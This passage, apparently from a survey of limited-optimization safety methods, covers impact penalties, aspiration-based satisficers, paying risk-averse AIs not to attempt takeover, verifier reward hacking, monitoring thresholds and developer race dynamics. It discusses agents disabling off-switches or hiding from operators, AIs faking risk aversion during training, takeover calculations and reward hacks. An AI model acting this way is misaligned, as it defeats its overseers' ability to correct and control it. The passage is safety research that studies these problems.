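At $\lambda = 0.67$, the paper's default, the agent takes the detour and loses only 0.008 of the original reward. Above 1, it never finishes the task. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so that early failures come from inaction.

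Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids some odd incentives. If the penalty measured change since the start, the agent would be penalized when a clock's hands moved. If it measured the difference from a world where the agent had never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The penalty also covers increases in the agent's abilities, because otherwise an agent facing shutdown could hide from its operators without penalty.

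But looking only one step ahead can make the penalty far too small. In another gridworld, the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. An agent that does nothing in the first step can still disable the switch in the second, so disabling it now appears to change the auxiliary value by only 1. Compared with being shut down, disabling it changes the value by 250. The basic version of AUP therefore failed this test. The fix is to use a model of the environment and compare disabling the switch with doing nothing for several steps in a row.

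### Results in a larger game

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green patterns earned nothing, and the researchers counted damage to them as side effects. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a small network derived from random exploration without any information about green cells. The table compares AUP with ordinary training by the same algorithm, PPO:

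| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% of PPO's |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% of PPO's |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's |

A penalty can't raise the best attainable reward, so PPO must have fallen short of it in the last task. The researchers suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning. The results also vary between sets of levels. In a second series of runs on the first task, AUP got 98% of PPO's reward with just over half its side effects, so the 28% may have been luck.

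A cruder penalty on any change to the grid often prevented more damage in the tasks where nothing moved by itself, but agents trained with it earned less reward. They usually earned none in tasks where cells appeared at random.

In these games, AUP reduced the agent's performance only slightly when $\lambda$ was well chosen, but the agent's behavior was sensitive to that choice. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving. These values aren't comparable with those in the gridworlds, because the penalty was scaled differently. AUP also doesn't prevent damage during training, before the agent has learned to avoid it.

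Neither set of experiments involved an agent capable of seeking power over people. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says that it does not reliably prevent power-seeking.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent runs, which takes some of the guesswork out of choosing it. The adjustment uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, and it guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Such a limit is more useful for minor harms, such as spilled paint, than for disasters that would be unacceptable even once.

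### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

A satisficer is free to take any plan that meets its target. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, use this freedom to make room for safety criteria. Their agent receives an *aspiration set*, a range of acceptable values for the expected totals of several quantities. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each becomes

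$$\{(o, a, c) : o, a \ge 0,\; c \le o + a = 10\},$$

where $o$ and $a$ are the numbers of oranges and apples and $c$ is the total cost in euros. The agent has no reason to buy an eleventh piece or to haggle the price down to nothing.

Before acting, the agent works backwards from the end of the task to find which totals it could still achieve, on average, from each state and after each action. It then passes the target forward in two alternating steps. In a state with target set $\mathcal{E}$, it gives each action $a$ it might take an achievable target set $\mathcal{E}_a$ and a probability $p(a)$, such that

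$$\sum_a p(a)\,\mathcal{E}_a \subseteq \mathcal{E}.$$

Once it has chosen an action, it gives each possible next state $s'$ an achievable target set $\mathcal{E}_{s'}$, such that

$$\sum_{s'} T(s')\,\bigl(f(s') + \mathcal{E}_{s'}\bigr) \subseteq \mathcal{E}_a,$$

where $T(s')$ is the probability of reaching $s'$ and $f(s')$ is what the step adds to the totals. Since the agent only ever passes on achievable targets, it is certain to meet the original one on average.

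Suppose an agent must buy ten pieces of fruit on average and ignores the price. In the first shop it can buy 0, 4 or 12 pieces. The second shop has 12 pieces half the time and 4 the other half, so it can supply up to 8 on average. If the agent buys 4 pieces in the first shop, it needs an average of 6 from the second. It could buy 9 when the second shop is well stocked and 3 when it isn't, or 8 and 4. Alternatively, the agent could toss a coin at the start. On heads it buys 12 pieces in the first shop and skips the second, and on tails it buys nothing in the first shop and everything in the second.

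All of these plans average ten pieces, so the agent can use a safety criterion to choose between them. With a criterion that penalizes unpredictable results, it would choose 4 pieces first and then 8 or 4, for a total of 12 or 8. In the full algorithm, the agent can use any criterion to pick a favourite action. It also picks other actions that can bring the average back towards the target, then gives the favourite as much probability as the target allows.

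The setting that designers adjust is the target set. The further it lies from the limits of what is achievable, the more freedom the agent has to choose using the criteria. In the example, a target of 20 pieces would leave no freedom, because the agent would have to buy everything in both shops. The performance given up is whatever lies beyond the target, so designers who know what is achievable can calculate it without an experiment.

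The benefit is harder to establish. The guarantee covers only the target, which the agent could meet by stealing ten oranges or by buying them. Protection against theft has to come from the safety criteria or from another quantity that the designers thought to include. The guarantee also assumes that the model of the task is complete and accurate and that no state ever recurs. It holds only on average, so a customer who wanted exactly ten pieces would get 12 or 8.

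### Making extra resources worth less

The third method concerns AI systems with goals nobody intended. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, it will cooperate only if it is offered at least half the universe.

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose a cheaper solution in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). Developers would train AIs to treat resources as having diminishing value, whatever else the AIs want, and then pay them for cooperating. The suggested utility of owning $w$ dollars is

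$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the degree of risk aversion. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*, because an agent with this utility accepts the same gambles whether it is rich or poor. Unlike a pessimistic agent, it averages over possible outcomes in the ordinary way. It is cautious because no prize, however large, is worth more than 1.

Let $\alpha$ be 0.01, and suppose that a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing. A takeover with a 50% chance of success then has an expected utility of at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it $x$ dollars, it prefers to cooperate when

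$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x > 100 \ln 51 \approx 393.2.$$

So $394 is enough to outbid the universe. If the AI discounts future income by 10% a year, this is a wage of about ten cents a day. The same calculation gives the offer needed in other cases:

| Chance that takeover succeeds | Chance that people pay | Smallest sufficient offer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
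| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 90% | 99% | $240 |
| 98% | 99% | $460 |
| 99.5% | 99% | None |

The AI's trust in the payment matters far more than the payment's size. An AI with an $\alpha$ of 0.000001 would need 10,000 times as much, or about $3.94 million in the second row, which might still be affordable for a very capable system.

A larger $\alpha$ isn't always safer. Once $\alpha$ exceeded about 0.07, an AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of $394. Large losses are another problem, because the utility has an upper limit but no lower one. At $\alpha = 0.01$, losing $2,000 has a utility of about −485 million. The AI would therefore turn down a near-certain fortune to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that loss. If it were equally averse to losses in human welfare, it might refuse any instruction that carried a tiny risk of disaster, so Forethought advises against combining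 this utility with a goal of maximizing welfare.

### What risk aversion costs

In principle, an AI that is cautious with its own money can still take risks with its employer's. Thornley and MacAskill compare such an AI to a hedge fund trader whose bonus rewards bold trades. A critic in *Risk averse AIs*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, objected that developers can only buy work as good as they can measure, which is a serious limitation for safety research. The reply was that developers could promise to pay bonuses later, once they can judge the work. With a five-year delay and the same 10% discounting, the $394 offer becomes about $633.

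Researchers have so far measured the drawbacks of risk aversion in hypothetical choices and standard tests. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that ordinary training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty already makes models more risk-averse. A 10% higher ethics score was associated with a 2–8% lower appetite for risk. The models' economic forecasts also became more cautious, which could discourage worthwhile risks.

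That caution is much weaker than the proposal requires. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the *risk premium*, the share of a gamble's expected value that a model gives up for certainty. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, this premium rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at $10 million. An agent with an $\alpha$ of 0.01 would accept $69 instead of a 50% chance of $10 million, a premium of more than 99.99%.

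### Training it, and trusting the training

Developers can safely train an AI on small gambles, but they need it to be cautious about the largest one possible. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on low-stakes choices, then tested it on choices involving hypothetical astronomical sums. The original model chose the safe option about 2% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to about 70%, DPO to 52%, and directly adjusting the model's internal activity to 39%.

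This is a large change across 98 orders of magnitude, but a 70% cooperation rate isn't a failsafe, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. An AI that cooperated 70% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of cooperating at every one of ten independent opportunities to rebel.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) instead described a risk-averse character in words and trained four models to behave as if the description were always in their prompt. The two Gemma models behaved almost like a prompted model, while the two Qwen models improved much less. Average scores on one standard test of general knowledge stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. But the largest model became too cautious on borderline gambles, and all four expressed a stronger preference for immediate reward. That preference could be a problem for the proposal, because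 an impatient AI would need larger deferred bonuses.

None of these tests gave a model a real opportunity to seize anything. A scheming AI might fake risk aversion during training, like any other trait. Thornley and MacAskill hope that such a simple preference can take hold before an AI is capable of scheming. They cite an earlier experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. That shows the behaviour can be taught quickly, but not that it would persist in an AI with a strong goal of its own.

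### When the gamble becomes safe

The last row of the payment table shows the limit of this protection. An AI certain of receiving $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so it would attempt a takeover only if it were more than 99.97% sure of success. A larger payment would raise that threshold slightly, but no payment would deter an AI that thinks a takeover is at least as likely to succeed as people are to pay.

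Critics worry that risk aversion only delays rebellion until it is likely to work. One commenter on LessWrong argued that risk-seeking AIs might be better, because a clumsy, failed takeover would give the world clearer evidence of danger than a deal would. Another worry was that very cautious schemers might never accept a deal. A defender replied that early attempts might succeed, and that even a 1% chance of success would be a considerable risk to take for evidence. Developers could also get evidence with less risk by giving an AI some money, telling it to donate it to a particular charity, and watching whether it does something else. The commenter still thought people would take a failed takeover more seriously, but agreed that risk-averse AIs would probably be preferable overall.

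The proposal is therefore mainly useful for a limited period, while AIs are capable enough to be dangerous but not yet sure they would win. It would use that period to pay AIs for revealing their true goals and for doing safety research. If that work doesn't produce a trustworthy successor before AIs become confident that a takeover would succeed, the payments will only have delayed the danger.

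## Is the tradeoff a general feature of robust alignment?

Every method so far involves some loss, but its size depends on what we measure. A restriction always lowers proxy reward if the optimizer is exact, but it may not lower true reward and often raises it. There can still be a real loss when designers want a guarantee, because they don't know where the proxy is wrong and have to rule out some good plans along with the bad ones.

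### Three curves

The stock-trading quantilizer from earlier illustrates all of this. Lowering its fraction $q$ makes it optimize harder.

The *proxy curve* plots protection against proxy reward. Expected profit rises from 7.3 million when the agent imitates human traders to 40 million when it always manipulates prices. More protection means less proxy reward by definition, since a restriction only removes options. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say it is "more or less true by definition" that MONA gets lower observed reward. A loss of proxy reward is therefore not evidence that a method makes an agent less useful.

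The *true-reward curve* plots how well a system achieves what its designers actually want against the amount of optimization. In the example, true reward starts at 6.5 million, rises to 9.9 million at $q = 0.3$, and ends at −900 million. Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in language models. If a system is past the peak, its designer can improve both safety and true reward by limiting its optimization.

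Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this curve turns downwards for a model trained against an automatic verifier, such as a set of tests for code. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let $p$ be the share of answers the verifier accepts and $h$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the proxy reward is $p$ and the true reward is $p(1-h)$. The true reward falls whenever

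$$p\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1-h)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

The left side is the rate at which accepted errors replace correct answers, and the right side is the rate at which rising acceptance adds correct answers. Suppose training raises acceptance from 50% to 60%. If the share of errors among accepted answers goes from 10% to 20%, correct answers rise from 45% to 48%. If it goes from 10% to 30%, they fall to 42%. The verifier's score is 60% in both cases.

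The decline can also reinforce itself, because accepted errors contribute to each training update in proportion to their share of accepted answers. As that share grows, training tends to push the model further towards making such errors.

The proxy reward doesn't show where the true reward peaks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the true reward may start to fall before the proxy reward levels off, so a stopping rule needs a separate, protected source of evidence about quality. For example, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting model had a higher win rate than one trained with a KL penalty.

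The *guarantee curve* compares the true reward that designers can guarantee with the most they could have obtained if they had known everything. The best trading plan, which uses better forecasts, is worth 11 million. Taylor's optimality theorem implies that designers who know only the average hidden cost of human trading can guarantee at most 9.9 million, and no choice of $q$ removes the 1.1 million gap.

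### The argument from ignorance

The case for a general tradeoff is that some very good plans can't be distinguished from very bad ones. Suppose an agent finds two strange plans with very high scores, one brilliant and one disastrous, and nobody can tell which is which. A rule that treats them alike must allow both or forbid both, so guaranteeing safety means giving up the brilliant plan.

Moya, Thornley and Lin prove a version of this for verifier training. Suppose answers A and B both pass the tests, but only A is correct in one possible world and only B is correct in another. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so everything the developers can log during training (prompts, answers, probabilities, gradients) is also the same. To make errors rarer without making correct answers rarer, an update must lower the probability of B but not A in the first world, and of A but not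 B in the second. No single update does both, and the training program has no information that distinguishes the two worlds. A KL penalty doesn't help, because it depends only on the policies and the verifier's verdicts.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* attributes such tied scores to evaluators that compress many qualities into one number. These evaluators may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

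The theorem assumes that developers know nothing about correctness beyond the verdicts, but in most real situations they know more. A programmer who sees code that just lists the expected test outputs can recognize a hack without a formal audit. The designers of a quantilizer also know how much harm the base policy does on average, which lets them cap the harm but doesn't tell them which unusual plans are good.

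Researchers who propose these methods mostly accept the tradeoff. Farquhar and colleagues describe a Pareto frontier between an agent's capability for "novel excellence" and the strength of the evidence that its actions are beneficial, where improving one requires giving up some of the other. Capability trades off against evidence of safety rather than safety itself, since a plan that people can't understand may still be safe.

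Cohen and colleagues are blunter about their pessimistic base policy. They promise decent superhuman performance without catastrophe, but offer "no roadmap to A+ performance". They write that any KL limit that prevents radically inhuman behaviour could also hold back a superhuman intelligence. They accept part of this loss deliberately, because they regard near-maximal reward as dangerous in itself when the reward is imperfect.

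### Whether the price lasts

An agent that learns may lose less performance to caution over time. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and can either act or abstain, when a single action can do unlimited damage. It proves that some caution is necessary and that caution has limits. Yet its cautious algorithm has sublinear *regret*, which means that its total shortfall compared with the best policy grows slowly enough for the average shortfall per decision to shrink towards zero.

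*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) has a similar result for an agent that can fall back on a trusted policy. The optimal policy earns less reward when the agent executes it safely, and the paper bounds this loss by the agent's uncertainty about its environment. The bound tightens as the agent learns how the environment works.

But the result about abstaining holds for a fixed distribution of situations. Cohen and colleagues' theorem about ordinary imitators concerned events that had never happened before, and simple new events keep occurring however long the record is. An agent whose world keeps changing may have to keep giving up performance for safety.

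*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that more data alone will remove the tradeoff. It proves a lower bound on regret for any learner when the available reward models can't represent the true reward exactly. The bound allows the number of badly modelled situations to grow with the amount of data, so it doesn't show that any fixed problem stays unsolved no matter how much data is added.

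### How information moves the guarantee

The strongest evidence against a fixed tradeoff is that designers can improve the guarantee by learning more about what the agent might do, without making it bolder. In the trading example, they can at first guarantee 9.9 million. If they investigate price manipulation and forbid it, their estimate of the average hidden cost falls from 0.79 to 0.70 million, and the best guarantee rises to 10.2 million. If they then investigate heavy borrowing and forbid that too, the top of the remaining list is all forecast trading, and the guarantee rises to 11 million, the best possible.

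In the extreme case, no restriction is needed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a proxy whose error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy the agent could follow. Write $S$ for the proxy score and $G$ for the true value, and let $\pi_S$ and $\pi_G$ be the policies that maximize each. Then

$$G(\pi_S) \;\ge\; S(\pi_S) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; S(\pi_G) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; G(\pi_G) - 2\varepsilon.$$

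If the proxy is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, a full maximizer loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true value. For example, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the proxy is never off by more than 0.01, the maximizer loses at most 0.02.

The bound requires a limit on the error for *every* policy, but tests only measure the average error over familiar ones. The flawed judge in an earlier section had a tiny average error on ordinary samples but was off by 2 points on the rare bad answers. With $\varepsilon = 2$ on a scale of that size, the bound guarantees nothing.

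Designers can also assume a limit on the error without measuring it, at some risk. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) analyses an algorithm that takes such a limit as an input. The guarantee still holds if the limit is too high, though it is weaker than necessary, but if the limit is too low, the proof may fail and leave only a trivial bound.

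Moya, Thornley and Lin avoid their own impossibility result by adding audits, each of which reveals whether an answer the verifier accepted is correct. They use the audits to compute a correction to the training update. At the current policy, the correction makes errors rarer and correct answers more common if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's effect of increasing errors. In their language model experiment, verifier reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed this decline with audits of only some of the answers.

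Someone has to do the work of investigating the borrowed trades and labelling the answers. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts understand to the area under a spotlight. Better oversight widens that area, and MONA keeps the agent inside it. Widening it takes labour and computing power, and keeping the agent inside it rules out any good strategies that the experts don't understand.

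### Some of the price is bad design

A method can also give up more performance than its protection requires. Wang and colleagues, whose regret-based method was discussed earlier, compared two kinds of pessimism about a reward model. One chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward. The other chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the same plausible reward function.

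Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 1 and answer B a score of 0, and its errors on the two could add up to 1.5 in absolute value. The two kinds of pessimism lead to these policies:

| What the agent protects | Chance of A | Chance of B | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret | Reward if the scores are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 50% | 50% | −0.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| Regret | 83% | 17% | −0.42 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

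The reward-protecting agent spreads its probability evenly even though A looks better. The regret-protecting agent still hedges, but it keeps most of its probability on A. Wang and colleagues prove that whenever the reward model ranks answers correctly, protecting regret yields at least as much true reward as protecting reward, even if the model's scores are wrong.

In their experiments, the reward-protecting method reached a peak true reward of only 0.79, little more than half the regret-protecting method's peak and well below that of ordinary training. The two pessimistic methods had the same information about the size of the errors and moved about equally far from the starting policy. But that information depended on the stronger reward model, which the researchers used to calibrate the error estimate and tune the settings. The regret-protecting agent in the table also has a lower floor,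 so it would be the wrong choice if −0.42 were a disaster and −0.25 were tolerable.

Reference resets improved the tradeoff without any new labels. Ackermann and colleagues found that runs with resets ended with significantly more true reward than runs without them, at about the same proxy reward. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which concerns guarantees. Resets may work because reward hacks tend to occur at narrow peaks in the reward, and nobody has shown that hacks always will.

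### Tradeoffs without a visible setting

Other safety methods may seem to avoid the tradeoff simply because they have no number to turn up or down. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's research strategy, and many of the methods they discuss have a performance cost:

- Developers could remove text about misaligned AI from the training data, so that models don't learn to expect it of themselves. Models might then be worse at helping with alignment research.
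- An agent could ask its user before any important action. This takes up the user's time, and it becomes more of a nuisance as agents become more reliable.
- Developers could insist that models reason in words people can read. If a less readable form of reasoning turns out to work better, this will hold models back.

Each of these methods has an adjustable setting, even if nobody has plotted the resulting tradeoff. Developers decide how much text to remove and which actions count as important.

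Monitoring also involves a tradeoff, set by the level of suspicion at which the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that flags 1% of harmless actions raises about 10,000 false alarms a day. A higher threshold might cut this to 100, but it would probably miss more of the ten harmful actions. Shah and colleagues also list delays, lost privacy and added complexity among the drawbacks of monitoring.

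Sometimes there is no tradeoff, at least for a while. For example, reasoning in words currently makes models both better at their tasks and easier to oversee.

Robust alignment generally requires giving something up, as most engineering does. Tests, monitors and audits mainly take money and time, and a developer can spend more on them without making the agent worse. A limit on optimization excludes some good plans because the designers still don't know which plans are safe. Like quantilizers and KL penalties, any method that promises safety without finding this out must give up some of the true reward the agent could attain.

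### The comparison with image classifiers

Image recognition researchers have had a similar argument. An *adversarially robust* classifier gives the right label even after an attacker slightly changes every pixel. Ordinary classifiers fail at this almost completely, and training them to resist attacks usually makes them less accurate on unaltered images.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the conflict can be unavoidable. In their example, an image has one strong feature that matches the label with probability $p$, say 95%, and a great many weak features. Each weak feature says little about the label, but together they almost determine it. An attacker can't change the strong feature, but can nudge all the weak ones enough to make them point the other way. A classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ must rely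 on the weak features, and its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

A classifier that is 99% accurate on normal images is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack. One that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. In this example, the robust classifier is four points less accurate on normal images, and no amount of data would close that gap.

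Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images with different labels, in the standard datasets they measured, were much further apart than the attacks could move them. So a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist, and the gap comes from the methods used to look for it.

Later results support both sides. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, that correctly labelled about 94% of normal images and 74% of images altered to fool it. Ordinary networks label more than 99% of the normal images correctly. They projected that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, roughly where human accuracy does, partly because some altered images no longer look like their original subjects. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) proved that a simplified transformer trained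 against attacks on many tasks can stay robust on new tasks, but it still lost accuracy and needed more examples.

The comparison supports a distinction between a tradeoff inherent in the problem and one that arises from not knowing the solution. For limited optimization, the tradeoff seems to be mostly of the second kind. In the trading example, a safe and excellent plan existed. The analogy is limited, though, because image researchers can check every label and know exactly what the attacker may do, whereas the designers of a capable agent may know neither the true reward nor the errors in the proxy.

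### DeepMind's assessment of the options

Shah and colleagues judge limited optimization by whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They don't expect satisficers and quantilizers to be worthwhile, because these restrict all of an agent's planning and execution uniformly. They think methods based on worst-case reasoning would also have large drawbacks in their purest forms, though better versions might reduce the drawbacks and keep the benefits. They are more hopeful about combining short horizons with approval.

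The evidence on uniform limits is mixed. In the earlier school mathematics runs, a KL penalty was useless or harmful when a reliable rule did the grading, which fits the assessment. But when a language model did the grading, the penalty prevented a collapse in the larger model's accuracy. That is a good return on a simple, uniform limit. (Shah and colleagues discuss satisficers and quantilizers in this passage, not KL penalties, so the result doesn't contradict them directly.)

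A quantilizer does badly when trusted behaviour almost never succeeds, as in the Sudoku example. But if trusted behaviour succeeds one time in ten and the proxy ranks successes at the top, a 0.1-quantilizer can succeed every time. The assessment therefore seems right for tasks well beyond what trusted systems can do, but too pessimistic for tasks they sometimes do well.

The evidence for short horizons is promising but limited. MONA's successes with language models were on two-step tasks, and Heath's best agent with learned approval usually failed at its task. The DeepMind strategy shares several authors with MONA, so the strategy's favourable assessment is not independent evidence. Shah and colleagues themselves say that most of these methods are untested in frontier systems and that more experiments are crucial.

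The comparison is also slightly uneven. A one-step horizon restricts optimization as uniformly as a quantilizer does, and MONA recovers the lost performance only because an overseer supplies information through approval. A quantilizer would also do better if an overseer improved its ranking scores.

### A setting that any developer can relax

A developer can weaken most of these limits by changing one number. Doing so immediately raises benchmark scores, which measure performance on the proxy, but it may also slightly raise the chance of a future disaster.

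Suppose two developers share a market and each earns 5. One that relaxes its limit alone takes 3 from the other. But every relaxed system also costs both developers 2 in expected accidents and lost trust. These invented numbers give the following profits for the developer making the choice:

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival relaxes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit | 5 | 0 |
| Relax the limit | 6 | 1 |

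Relaxing pays better whatever the rival does, so both relax and earn 1 each instead of 5.

Competition doesn't always push this way. A chatbot optimized past the peak of its true-reward curve gives worse answers, and customers leave if they notice. They won't buy a model that fills its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags. Competition therefore pushes developers towards the amount of optimization that is best for the qualities customers can see, but it gives little protection against harms that are rare, delayed or borne by other people.

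Shah and colleagues discuss this only briefly. They warn that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may not accomplish much, and they call for shared standards to prevent a race to the bottom.

A standard for these settings would be hard to write. A minimum value of $\beta$ for the KL penalty would guarantee little, because the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the reward. A cap on total KL divergence would be more meaningful, but a developer could get around it by choosing a permissive base policy or resetting that policy during training. A rule that required evidence, such as independent tests of the finished system, would be harder to evade.

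Methods that supply information are less exposed to this pressure once they are in place. Discarding a set of audited answers makes the reward signal worse, and usually the product too, whereas relaxing a KL penalty may improve the score the same day. For methods that rely on audits, the pressure comes earlier, when the developer decides whether to pay for them.
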